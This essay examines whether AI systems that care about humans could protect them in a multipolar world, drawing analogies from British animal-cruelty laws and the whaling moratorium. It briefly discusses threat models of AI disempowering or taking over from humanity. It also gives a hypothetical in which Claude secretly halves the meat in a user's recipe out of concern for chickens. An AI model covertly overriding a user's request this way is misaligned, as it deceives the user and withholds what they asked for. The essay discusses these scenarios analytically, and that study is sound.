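# Animal advocacy coalitions as a model for AI systems that champion human interests

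## The proposal and the comparison behind it

Animal advocates campaign, lobby lawmakers, bring lawsuits and buy land to win protection for animals, which take no part in this work. A hen cannot vote, hire a lawyer, go on strike or threaten anyone, and she has nothing to trade that her owner could not take. Yet many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, and some of these laws extend well beyond the animals people find lovable. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers lobsters and octopuses. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, cites the Act as an example of the precautionary principle, which holds that when nobody is sure whether a creature can suffer, it is safer to err on the side of protecting it.

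A party with no vote, weapon or bargaining power can still gain legal protection if some powerful people take up its cause. Some writers on AI hope that the same could happen to humans. They picture a future in which AI systems hold most of the economic and military power and humans hold very little. If a few of those systems cared about humans and worked to protect them, as campaigners do for hens, humans might keep their lives and liberties even if they could not defend these themselves. An *advocate* here is a member of the powerful group who spends effort or money to protect a weaker party, the *beneficiary*, that cannot protect itself. A *pro-human AI system* is one that gives human welfare some weight for its own sake and acts on it.

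### A world with many AI systems

The hope applies only to a *multipolar world*, in which many AI systems, or the groups that run them, share power and none is in charge of the rest. The draft paper *The polarity problem* uses the term more narrowly, calling a future multipolar if several artificial superintelligences shape it, whether they cooperate or fight, and unipolar if only one does. Under a single ruling system, there could be no caring minority for humans to rely on, and their treatment would depend on whether that system cared about them.

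Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, uses a stricter definition, in which the systems have different goals and none can destroy or control another. Wu thinks such a standoff is quite possible because a leading system needs time to turn a breakthrough into power. For example, chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not go off until July 1945. Rivals can use such a delay to catch up, and they need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to dominate.

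Wu also argues that humans would be safer in this world than under a single AI system. If one system tried to exterminate humanity, a rival might interfere because it expected this to help its competitor more than itself. Systems busy competing with each other might also leave humans some room to recover.

Wu's argument has a gap, because the rival in the example has no interest in humans and wants only to deny a competitor an advantage. If the two could agree to split the gain, the rival would have no reason to interfere, and very capable AI systems may be good at striking such agreements. European states fought one another for centuries, yet at the Berlin conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. A balance of power protects the parties to it, and humans may not be among them. Carlsmith (2022) makes the same point about catastrophe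 in general in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that many competing systems can disempower humanity as thoroughly as one can, and that what matters is whether humans "have been left out".

### Need, retaliation and advocacy

A weak party can be safe because the powerful need it, because it can retaliate, or because some of the powerful speak for it.

The most familiar reason for a powerful group to look after a weaker one is that it needs them. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses bees as an example. People could wipe them out, but bees pollinate crops, so self-interest is reason enough to keep them flourishing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of what citizens get from their governments also depends on being needed. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave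 them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems come to do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue, ordinary states could gradually come to depend less on their citizens too.

Being needed guarantees less than it seems to, even while the need lasts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction, because it would then starve. This protects the prey as a species, but not the individual animals that are eaten. Similarly, people need chickens more than almost any other bird, yet they keep a great many of them in cages.

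Retaliation works differently. Two states with nuclear weapons leave each other alone because each expects an attack to end in its own destruction. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the arrangement fails once one side finds a reliable way to destroy the other. They think any bargain between humans and an AI system that aims to preserve itself would also probably hold only until the system could win. Inside a country, the equivalents are strikes, uprisings and soldiers' refusal to fire. Kulveit and colleagues think automated policing and armies could weaken these too.

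When the powerful neither need nor fear a weak party, it must rely on advocates, the subject of the following sections. Sympathy alone does not make advocates effective. They also need power that the weak party lacks, so that others need or fear them. A politician who ignores animal campaigners, for example, may lose their votes, and a supermarket may lose their custom.

### The argument in four premises

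Written out, the hope for humans rests on four premises:

1. Power stays divided among many AI systems or the groups that run them.
2. Some of those systems care about humans.
3. The systems that care have leverage over the ones that do not.
4. Protecting humans stays cheap enough for the protection to last.

Later sections test each of these. The six animal cases are mainly evidence about leverage and cost, since nobody doubts that some people care about animals.

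Whether some AI systems would care about humans is much less certain, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued over whether even slight concern is likely. Van Belle expects superintelligent systems to vary more in their morals than people do, with some devoted to helping weaker beings and others purely selfish. Van Belle has high confidence in this expectation, but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it and that the "evil" systems might prevail. Variety alone is therefore no reason to expect the caring systems to have any influence.

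The leverage premise serves that purpose. Wu describes a middle scenario in which humans join forces with the AI systems that support them, fight the ones that want to be rid of them, and try to convert the rest. Wu thinks humans could probably win, but concedes that they might not. The scenario doesn't specify what the friendly systems would have that the hostile ones want or fear losing.

Land, energy and computing power that go to humans are not available for anything else. Kulveit and colleagues warn that competition will push decision-makers to cut humans out of one activity after another, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. This is a form of *selection pressure*, in which systems that devote less to goals other than their own growth tend to gain resources and copies at the expense of those that devote more. A sincere and influential pro-human AI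 system could still slowly lose ground in this way.

The premises also all have to be true at once. Somebody who gave each an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the whole argument at about 41 per cent. But they are not independent, and at least one makes another less likely. The more evenly AI systems share power, the harder they may have to compete, and the less any of them can spare for humans. A single secure ruler could more easily be generous. If the argument fails, humans could still be safe, but for some other reason.

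### Factory farms and nature reserves

Writers on AI draw opposing lessons from the comparison with animals, one of which is a warning. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses the moral gap between humans and animals as a model of the risk. People design farms, pet-care routines and laboratory experiments around animals, and a superintelligent system might similarly arrange simpler minds to suit itself. It might, for instance, "domesticate" humans by manipulating what they want. *Moral patienthood*, a video script from the newsletter Frontier Animals, says such a system could regard people as irrelevant, like ants, as companions, like pets, or as a resource, like the animals in factory farms. None of this requires ill will. Bengio and colleagues note that human activity is now driving a mass extinction that nobody intended.

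The hopeful version of the comparison draws on nature reserves and horses. Horse numbers fell steeply after cars and tractors took over their work, and many of the horses alive today are kept because people enjoy having them around. People can therefore stay attached to animals they no longer need, but only a fraction of the horse population survived this way, on terms the owners set.

Some writers go further and suggest that kindness to animals now might help humans later. *Moral patienthood* quotes Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work, who counts mercy towards other species among the things that might "by symmetry" improve humanity's chances with advanced AI. Van Belle suggests how this could work: an AI system might treat humans well in the hope that its more powerful successors will treat it well. This might work, but only if the successors knew how their predecessor had behaved and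 gave that some weight, and it is hard to see what would make them do so.

Humans run both factory farms and nature reserves, and often the same person pays for both. The claim that AI systems will treat humans as humans treat animals is therefore too vague to be much of a prediction until we know why humans have treated horses better than hens. Humans also have an advantage that animals lacked, because they are building the AI systems and can try to shape what those systems care about.

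### Caring systems and obedient agents

Suppose a woman has an AI agent that manages her savings, reads her contracts and negotiates with other people's agents. The agent may serve her very well, but it extends power she already has. She owns it or pays for it, and if she loses her money or her rights over it, the agent will work for whoever has them next. It is like a hired lawyer, who won't represent her for long if she can't pay. A pro-human AI system would still have a reason to protect her when she could no longer give orders, and only a system of that kind is an advocate in the sense meant here.

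*Moral patienthood* describes researchers at Anthropic as trying to create AI with good values, and researchers at OpenAI as trying to make AI obedient while blocking particular dangerous behaviours. The contrast is rough, since both companies do some of each, but the script's main example shows why it matters. A factory owner replaces a middle manager with an AI system that takes the owner's orders and decides whom to fire, what to pay, and whether an employee may have a day off to take her dog to the vet. Where the law and company policy don't settle a decision, a purely obedient system has only the owner's goals to guide it, so perfect obedience to one person can leave everyone else unprotected.

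Caring has its own problems. In a hypothetical from the same script, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for a chicken Alfredo recipe, and Claude cares enough about chickens to quietly halve the meat. Anthropic might notice and train the habit away, or the user might switch to a competitor's product. Either response would select against the caring system. A system can also care about people without respecting their choices, as in Wu's example of an AI system that sets out to make people happy and does it with drugs.

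### Baptists and bootleggers

Advocates sometimes have allies who do not care about the beneficiary. The economist Bruce Yandle found such alliances after joining the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to fight costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid that he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

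Yandle's explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), uses the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, Protestants with a long record of preaching against drink, lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also supported the laws because they shut down their legal competitors for one day a week. Both groups gained, and the regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer.

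In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle generalized the story, claiming that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The Baptists give politicians a moral case that they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers provide money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. The two groups disagree over the details, since a bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales but would strongly oppose a ban on Sunday drinking.

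In one of Yandle's examples, court decisions and regulations in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but the loss of so much federal timber raised lumber prices sharply, and the company's profit for one quarter rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million. The owl's forest was protected in that case, but such bargains can also bend a rule away from its purpose. Rules under the Clean Air Act in 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, along with the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, whose cleaner western competitors lost much of their advantage.

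Yandle argues from examples he picked and does not count the moral campaigns that succeeded even though nobody stood to profit, so the claim that lasting rules need both groups goes beyond his evidence. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018) found that the pattern still fitted what she had seen in government under several administrations, which is more evidence of the same kind.

An *ally with other motives* is a coalition partner who backs a protection for profit, status or power. The rival AI system in Wu's example would be one, because it blocks an extermination to keep a competitor from gaining by it. Humans might welcome its help, but they could not count on keeping it. Yandle noted in 1983 that new technology can turn businesses against regulations that once sheltered them. He cited the telephone company AT&T, which came to see more profit in the fields its protected monopoly barred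 it from entering.

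## Britain's first laws against cruelty to animals, 1800 to 1876

Britain's first law against cruelty to animals, passed in 1822, had support from people who cared about horses and cattle, and from people more worried about gambling, theft and lost working days. It had few sponsors in Parliament, and for two decades most of their colleagues voted against them, laughed at them or stayed away.

Before these laws, English law treated animals only as property. Someone who maimed a horse to spite its owner committed a crime against the owner. In 1798 the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, tried a man named John Shaw, whose master had refused to lend him a horse. Witnesses had seen Shaw gripping the horse's tongue and beating its head with the butt of a whip, and it died the same day, its tongue almost torn out. Nobody doubted what he had done, but the court acquitted him for lack of proof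 that he bore malice towards his master. The law reformer Sir Samuel Romilly described the case to the House of Commons in 1809, according to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates.

### The failed bills of 1800 and 1809

Sir William Pulteney's bill of 1800 would have banned bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull in front of a crowd. George Canning, a future prime minister, told the Commons that the sport "inspired courage", and the bill lost by two votes. The Times approved of the result, according to The Independent. Another bill failed in 1802.

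Thomas Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, thought the first campaign had confused its principle by also aiming to stop a sport that drew labourers away from their masters' work. His own bill of 1809 put the animals first. In his speech to the Lords, printed in Hansard, he complained that animals "have no rights" in law and argued that God had given humans dominion over them as a trust. The preamble applied this principle to every animal, but the enforceable part covered only those kept for work or food. Erskine admitted the gap, saying that going further might defeat the whole bill. He included bulls and left the courts to decide whether baiting them was cruel.

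William Windham, who had defended bull-baiting against the earlier campaign, opposed the bill in the Commons. He agreed that people should treat animals humanely, but he thought humanity was a duty like charity or gratitude, which no law could define well enough to enforce. Magistrates would therefore punish whatever offended them. He also argued that if a traveller told a post boy, who rode and drove hired horses, to hurry or lose his pay, the boy would be prosecuted for whipping them. Meanwhile "a house of hunters and shooters" would carry on killing animals for fun. Romilly replied that juries already had to judge when a master had beaten an apprentice too hard, and could do the same for a horse.

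On 13 June the Commons voted 40 to 27 to consider the bill in detail. But it was late, and when a member asked for a count, no more than eighteen were present, so the House had to adjourn. Two days later the bill lost by 37 votes to 27, according to Hansard.

### Martin's Act and the Act of 1835

Richard Martin, the member for Galway, tried again in 1821. When a colleague proposed adding donkeys to his bill, members laughed so loudly that a newspaper reporter couldn't hear the reasons given. The bill passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. Martin returned the next year, claiming the support of the London magistrates and of every pulpit in the city, and won the main vote by 29 to 18, according to Hansard's *Ill Treatment of Cattle Bill*. About one in fourteen of the 658 members of the Commons voted.

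Martin won with 29 votes, only two more than Erskine had when he lost, but half as many opponents turned up. Windham had died in 1810, the magistrates' backing made the bill look respectable, and Martin was well known for his jokes and good at getting the House to laugh with him. Any of these may have helped, but it's impossible to tell which did from the votes alone.

Before the bill left the Commons, the barrister James Scarlett objected that nobody could say where the principle would stop. According to Hansard, he asked why Parliament should not also punish people for boiling lobsters or eating oysters alive.

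The new law, *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle*, soon became known as Martin's Act. It made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" horses, mules, donkeys, sheep, cows, oxen and "other cattle". The fine ran from ten shillings to £5, with up to three months in prison for anyone who did not pay. Owners were liable as well as their servants, which broke with the idea that a man could do as he liked with his own horse.

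The law did not protect dogs or cats, and the Court of King's Bench excluded adult bulls by ruling that they were not "cattle", although cows were. According to Hansard, a member presenting petitions from Staffordshire against bull-baiting described this ruling to the Commons in 1828. Martin had meanwhile kept introducing bills to extend the law. In 1824 he sought protection for dogs, cats and monkeys, and Hansard notes that a member asked whether he included rats, which he did not. Two years later he brought 52 petitions, listed in Hansard, against bear-baiting, dog-fighting and similar sports, again without success.

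Joseph Pease, a Quaker MP for Durham, finally got the wider law through in 1835. He won the one vote recorded in Hansard's *Cruelty to Animals* by 30 to 16. His *Cruelty to Animals Act* extended protection to bulls, dogs and all other domestic animals, and anyone who kept a place for baiting animals or fighting cocks now faced a fine of up to £5 a day. People who impounded animals had to feed them, and if they failed to for 24 hours, any passer-by could enter and do so. But the maximum fine for ordinary cruelty fell from £5 to 40 shillings, and the maximum prison term for not paying it fell from three months to fourteen days.

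### What the allies wanted

Many of the same people had campaigned against slavery. When war with France stalled the effort to abolish the slave trade in the 1790s, some abolitionists began campaigning against bull-baiting. In 1807, after the trade was abolished, their leader William Wilberforce asked a friend what they should abolish next. Wilberforce was also an evangelical, one of the Protestants who wanted to reform the nation's morals. Evangelicals considered cruelty a sin that harmed the person who committed it as well as the animal. Wilberforce told the Commons in 1809 that Erskine's bill would teach "the ignorant" to think more highly of animals, and that the gain in happiness would be almost too large to calculate.

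Magistrates and employers had more practical concerns. Martin told the Commons in 1825 that he had spoken to nearly every police magistrate in London and, according to Hansard, that they believed baiting led the poor into gambling and trained them as thieves. Romilly similarly recommended Erskine's bill as a way to prevent murders, arguing that people who tortured animals might go on to kill humans. The preamble to the 1835 Act combines concern for the suffering of "dumb animals" with concern about the "demoralization of the people" and the danger that badly driven cattle posed to life and property.

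Employers who wanted their labourers at work on baiting days come closest to the bootleggers in Yandle's story. Most of the other allies had little to gain financially, and they rarely had to choose between keeping public order and preventing cruelty. But their interest in order did lead them to attack bull-baiting, which drew rowdy crowds, before stag hunting, which didn't cause riots.

### Enforcement by a charity

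Parliament provided nobody to enforce Martin's Act, and London had no professional police force until 1829, so the Act relied on bystanders. Someone who saw a man beating a donkey had to swear a complaint before a magistrate, who could summon the man and hear witnesses. The prosecution had to begin within ten days. If the magistrate thought the complaint frivolous, he could order the bystander to pay the accused up to 20 shillings, twice the minimum fine for cruelty. Few people would take that trouble over a stranger's donkey, but Martin did, and in one early case he brought the animal into court.

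Arthur Broome, a clergyman, saw that the law needed an organisation to support it. His first attempt to found one failed in 1822, and a similar society in Liverpool had failed some years before, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The History of the RSPCA*. On 16 June 1824, Broome and 21 other men, including Martin and Wilberforce, met at a London coffee house and founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Queen Victoria allowed it to add "Royal" to its name in 1840, making it the RSPCA.

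Bystanders would not bring cruelty cases, so the Society paid inspectors to watch how drovers treated animals at the London livestock markets and take offenders before a magistrate. The inspectors had no special powers and used the same right to prosecute that any citizen had. The 1835 Act made prosecution cheaper by giving whoever brought a successful case half the fine, plus costs. The work could be dangerous, and one inspector, James Piper, died of his injuries in 1838, according to the RSPCA's *Our history*.

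The Society took 63 offenders to court in its first six months, according to Shepherd's account in a museum's history of the charity. Anderson (2016), in an article on agricultural law, puts the total for the 1830s at 1,357 prosecutions, mostly in London. By the 1890s the Society had 120 inspectors across the country, and it brought 71,657 prosecutions in that decade, more than fifty times as many as in the 1830s. These figures show how much policing the Society could pay for, but not whether cruelty was falling, since more inspectors will find more of it.

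The arrangement has lasted for two centuries. The RSPCA still describes itself as the primary prosecutor of animal welfare offences in England and Wales. It has no statutory powers to investigate or prosecute, and its inspectors need the police or a local authority to enter a property or seize an animal. The RSPCA's *Our role in animal cruelty prosecutions* explains that its cases are private prosecutions, which anyone may bring. More than 90 per cent of them succeed, by its own figures. Enforcement of the criminal law on animal cruelty therefore depends heavily on donations to a charity.

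### The 1876 Act on animal experiments

The Society's method worked less well against scientists. In August 1874 the French physiologist Eugène Magnan injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe at a medical meeting in Norwich, to show that this caused epilepsy. Some of the doctors present were appalled, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one of the dogs free. The RSPCA prosecuted Magnan and three English colleagues, but the court did not convict the colleagues because they had arranged the demonstration without taking part in it. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* describes the campaign that grew out of this case.

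Frances Power Cobbe, a writer and campaigner for women's suffrage, asked the RSPCA to lead a movement against vivisection (experiments on live animals). More than six hundred people backed her request, including the poets Tennyson and Browning and two archbishops. The RSPCA had doctors and scientists among its supporters, and its president publicly disowned her effort, so she formed her own society. In May 1875 Lord Henniker introduced a bill she had commissioned. It would have allowed experiments to continue, but only in registered premises open to inspection, and would have required anaesthetics unless the experimenter held a personal licence from the Home Secretary.

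Eight days later Lyon Playfair introduced a rival bill in the Commons. Charles Darwin, Thomas Huxley and the physiologist John Burdon Sanderson had helped to prepare it, and it would have regulated only painful experiments. Neither bill passed, and the government appointed a Royal Commission instead. The witness who most damaged the experimenters' case was the physiologist Emanuel Klein, who said he used anaesthetics only to keep animals from scratching him. Huxley complained that Klein had helped their enemies more than the enemies could have helped themselves.

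The government's bill of May 1876 gave Cobbe much of what she wanted, and its ban on all experiments on dogs and cats went further than she had asked the year before. Doctors then organised and persuaded ministers that the bill endangered British physiology. The Act that became law in August was the first in the world to regulate experiments on live animals, but it was weaker than the bill. It let scientists use dogs, cats and horses, even without anaesthetic if they showed that the experiment needed those animals. Every licence lasted a year and required the backing of a professor of medicine and the president of one of eleven scientific or medical bodies. Experiments had to have a medically useful purpose, and scientists could not perform them in public.

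Anyone could take a carter to court, but a prosecution under the 1876 Act needed the Home Secretary's written permission. In 1882 medical scientists founded a lobby group, the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research, and by the following year it was quietly reviewing licence applications and advising the Home Secretary on them. Hamilton reports that the number of licences rose a hundredfold over twenty years. The field was tiny to begin with, since Burdon Sanderson had estimated that the country had about fifteen experimental physiologists, and it would have grown under almost any rules. Still, Cobbe had wanted outsiders to judge the scientists, and the scientists' own association was now helping to decide who got a licence. Her movement increasingly demanded the total abolition of vivisection and split over that demand.

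### Fox hunting and the charge of class bias

Drovers and cockfighters had no association to advise the Home Secretary, and critics said from the beginning that the cruelty laws were aimed at the poor. Windham suggested renaming Erskine's bill as one for "oppressing certain classes among the lower orders". In 1821, according to Hansard, another member complained that Martin's bill would punish servants but not the owners who drove their horses too far and too fast. Sir Matthew White Ridley made a similar objection to the 1835 bill, which interfered with the amusements of the poor but spared shooting, fishing and coursing (the pursuit of hares with dogs).

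The reformers gave critics ample grounds to accuse them of class bias. The chairman of the SPCA's first meeting hoped to spread the moral feeling of a superior class among "the lower orders", and the historian Chien-hui Li places the whole movement among campaigns against working-class vice. After 1835 a publican could be fined for every day he kept a badger pit open, but a landowner faced no penalty for keeping a pack of foxhounds.

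But the critics seldom asked Parliament to protect foxes. Windham said he would "lament the day" that field sports disappeared, and if he had got his way, the law would have protected neither foxes nor carthorses. The laws also reached beyond the poor. Erskine blamed owners for a hundred acts of cruelty for every one by a servant, cockfighting had both rich and poor followers, and the 1876 Act regulated some of the most respectable men in the country.

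The charge is right about what the laws left out. The most likely reason is that reformers could gather only about thirty votes, so they won only when most members did not care enough to come and vote. A bill against fox hunting would probably have filled the chamber with opponents.

Parliament did not ban hunting with hounds in England and Wales until 2004, 169 years after it banned baiting. An earlier version of the bill ran out of time in the Lords, where peers spent two days on five of about fifty amendments, according to Horse & Hound's *Hunting Bill thrown out*. The government eventually used the Parliament Act, which allows the Commons to pass a law without the Lords' consent. The Labour MP Rachel Hopkins (2022), in *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, still complained of loopholes and of trail hunting, in which hounds are supposed to follow a scent that people have laid.

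## The moratorium on commercial whaling

Whales spend much of their lives in waters that belong to no country, so no single parliament could protect them as Britain's had protected carthorses. Their advocates turned to the International Whaling Commission, which whaling countries had set up to preserve their supply of whales. In 1982 a coalition mostly of states with no whaling industry outvoted the whaling countries and set the commercial catch at zero. Three countries still hunt whales commercially, which they can do because the commission's treaty lets members opt out of its rules or leave.

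### How the International Whaling Commission works

In 1946 the main whaling countries signed a treaty that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The treaty's stated purpose was to conserve whales so as to allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". The campaigner Clare Perry calls the early IWC a "whaler's club" in Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026).

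The International Whaling Commission managed whaling badly. For more than two decades it set a single limit for the main Antarctic catch, measured in "blue whale units". One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. Because crews could fill the limit with any of these species, they had reason to hunt the largest whales first and move on to smaller ones when the largest ran short. The Soviet Union also hid about 180,000 kills from the Commission.

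Any state can join the IWC, even if it has never hunted whales, and each member has one vote. The treaty's catch limits are in an annex called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains, while a resolution needs only a simple majority but isn't binding. A member that formally objects to a Schedule change before the deadline doesn't have to obey it.

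The three-quarters rule creates a *veto point*, a stage in lawmaking at which a minority can block a change. As long as whaling countries held more than a quarter of the votes, they could block a ban.

### The vote of 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. Supporters proposed it to the IWC that year and in each of the next two, but failed each time to get the required three-quarters of the votes, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. Campaigners also sought public support. In 1975 Greenpeace activists steered small inflatable boats between Soviet whalers and the sperm whales they were chasing, and brought back film for television.

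Despite public sympathy, opponents of whaling needed more votes in the Commission to change the Schedule. Many countries that had never hunted whales began joining in 1979, and the Commission grew from its original 15 members to 37 by 1982, by EBSCO's count. Lobbyists were responsible for some of this growth. Lonsdale, a co-founder of the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, credits her colleague Allan Thornton with helping to persuade governments to back a ban while he worked for Greenpeace. The enlarged Commission took smaller steps first. In 1979 it barred factory ships, which process whales at sea, from hunting any species except the relatively small minke whale, and it made the Indian Ocean a sanctuary.

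The moratorium passed at Brighton on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* shows that every vote against came from a country with a whaling industry: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil. Spain, which also had one, voted in favour. Abstentions don't count towards the total, so the supporters had 78 per cent of the vote. They needed three-quarters, and two more votes against would have defeated them. The whales' advocates won because new countries came to vote, whereas Richard Martin's cattle bill got through the Commons in 1822 when most members stayed away.

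The decision set every commercial catch limit at zero from 1986. It also committed the Commission to review the science by 1990 and consider other limits. Governments that thought whaling was wrong could therefore vote alongside governments that only wanted a pause until scientists had better estimates of how many whales were left.

### American fishing sanctions

The IWC cannot fine a member or seize its ships, but the United States could penalize whaling countries economically. It had pressed for a moratorium since 1972, under several presidents and with almost unanimous support in Congress, according to a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (1982). Congress had passed two laws that provided for such penalties. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 let the president ban fish imports from a country that undermined an international conservation agreement. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required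 the government to cut such a country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, though Peru later withdrew its objection. Japanese boats also caught fish off Alaska worth far more than the country's whaling. In 1984 Japan and the United States made a deal under which Japan would drop its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States would not impose sanctions in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required sanctions at once. They lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, and Japan withdrew its objection.

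American fishing companies had their own reason to like these sanctions, since they wanted foreign boats out of American waters whatever happened to the whales. Like the bootleggers in Yandle's story, they were allies with a different motive. By the end of the 1980s American boats had taken over the fishing off Alaska, and Japan had lost its share there despite giving up its objection to the moratorium. The companies' success left the United States with no fishing rights to withhold, so it could no longer use that threat.

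The United States has never banned a country's imports over whaling. The option remained available, but using it would have meant a trade dispute with a friendly country. Norway killed 752 minke whales in 1986–87, after the moratorium began, and then suspended its commercial hunt under the threat of sanctions, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. When Norway resumed the hunt in 1993, President Clinton's government formally found it in breach but imposed no sanctions.

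### Recruits and vote-buying

Like the campaigners, Japan could fill the Commission with friendly states. *Whaling moratorium threatened*, an article in the left-wing Australian newspaper Green Left, lists poor countries that joined after receiving Japanese aid and voted with Japan, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali. It repeats a claim by Sea Shepherd, a group known for ramming and blocking whaling ships, that Togo's delegate arrived two days late with the $13,000 membership fee in Japanese yen in a brown paper bag. Togo and Japan insist that Togo made its own decision.

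Supporters of whaling say their opponents were the first to use money to bring countries into the IWC. Francisco Palacio, a former Greenpeace consultant, told *Forbes* in 1991 that campaigners had singled out poor and newly independent countries before the 1982 vote and helped them with their membership papers and dues. The World Wildlife Fund has also been accused of using money for a panda reserve to bring China into the IWC, though China abstained in the 1982 vote.

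None of this proves that anyone sold a vote. Rich countries on both sides give aid to many poor ones, and being landlocked is not evidence of corruption, since Switzerland and Slovakia are also members. But small states with no stake in whaling have little reason to resist a donor that cares a lot about it, and they can change sides. Antigua and Barbuda and St Lucia both voted for the moratorium in 1982. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution to open a path back to commercial whaling, and St Lucia co-sponsored it, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026).

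By the 2000s Japan's recruiting had nearly evened the two sides. CBS News' *Commercial Whaling Ban Upheld* reports that a proposal to resume whaling failed 29 to 23 in 2005. The next year, according to *Another close call whaling moratorium*, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", but Japan needed three-quarters of the vote to change a catch limit. The three-quarters rule, which had protected whalers before 1982, now protected the moratorium. It also makes further protection harder to pass, and a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed again in 2026.

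### Moral campaigning or commercial decline

An account less flattering to campaigners is that whaling declined because whales became scarce and demand fell. Manufacturers found cheaper substitutes for the whale oil they used in soap and margarine and the sperm whale oil they used as a lubricant. If this is the main reason whaling shrank, most of the decline should have come before the ban, countries should have quit when whaling became unprofitable, and hunting should have increased again as whales recovered. If moral campaigning was the main cause, catches should have dropped after the campaign won, even for plentiful species, and the ban should have outlasted the shortage of whales.

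Humane Society International puts the total commercial catch of the 20th century at 2,894,094 whales, with an average of 70,000 a year at the peak. The figures below are rounded, and those after 1986 are differences between campaign groups' running totals.

| Period | Average catch per year |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 70,000 |
| 1970s | 35,000 |
| 1980–82 | 15,000 |
| 1986–2005 | 1,200 |
| 2006–2017 | 1,200 |
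| 2018–2024 | 800 |

Around four-fifths of the fall from the peak came before the vote, which fits the commercial explanation. It also fits that Britain stopped whaling in the Antarctic in 1963 and the Netherlands a year later, long before either voted for a moratorium. By 1982 most of the states in favour had no whaling jobs to lose. Remaining demand is weak, and the Animal Welfare Institute (2018), which campaigns against whaling, describes the modern industry as propped up by government subsidies.

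The commercial explanation is much weaker after 1982. By then whalers were taking mostly minkes, which were far from extinct. By the early 1990s the IWC's own scientists had developed a cautious way to calculate how many whales a country could safely take. The Commission refused to use it to set any quota, as EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban* recounts, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. Members who cared only about maintaining the stock should have accepted a small hunt. When Japan asked again in 2018 to resume commercial whaling, Australia's commissioner, quoted by Courthouse News, cited concern for the animals' welfare as well as the environment.

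Commercial decline therefore probably explains most of the drop in the number of whales killed each year, and it left fewer opponents by the time of the vote. It does not explain why commercial hunting stayed illegal for species that could have survived it, for which the campaigners and the governments they persuaded deserve most of the credit.

Japan's complaint that the majority broke its word has some merit too. Members promised a review in the 1982 text, but many did not intend to allow whaling whatever the review found. The industry had joined the commission to manage whales, and most members now wanted to stop whaling.

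### Norway's objection and Iceland's return

Norway never withdrew its objection, so its hunt is legal under the treaty. The government set its own quota of 296 minke whales in 1993 and raised it over the years to 1,286. Fierce foreign criticism and Sea Shepherd's attempts to block the whalers in the first season did not stop the hunt.

Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object to it in time, so it was bound by it. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the ban, according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *International Whaling Commission fact sheet* (2013). Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006, although several members dispute whether a state can leave a treaty and rejoin it without accepting all of it.

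### "Scientific" whaling and the court case of 2014

Japan had given up its objection, so it used a different clause of the treaty, which lets any member issue permits to kill whales for research and decide for itself how many. The clause also requires researchers to process the carcasses, so the meat can be sold. Japan began research whaling in 1987, as its commercial hunt in the Antarctic was ending.

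Sea Shepherd's ships followed the Japanese fleet south and obstructed it. In the season that ended in 2013, Japan caught 103 Antarctic minke whales, the fewest since the programme began. According to Taipei Times (2013), the Japanese ships spent 21 days of a 48-day expedition avoiding the activists. Japan's fisheries minister accused the activists of "unforgivable sabotage", and a US judge had called them pirates earlier that year.

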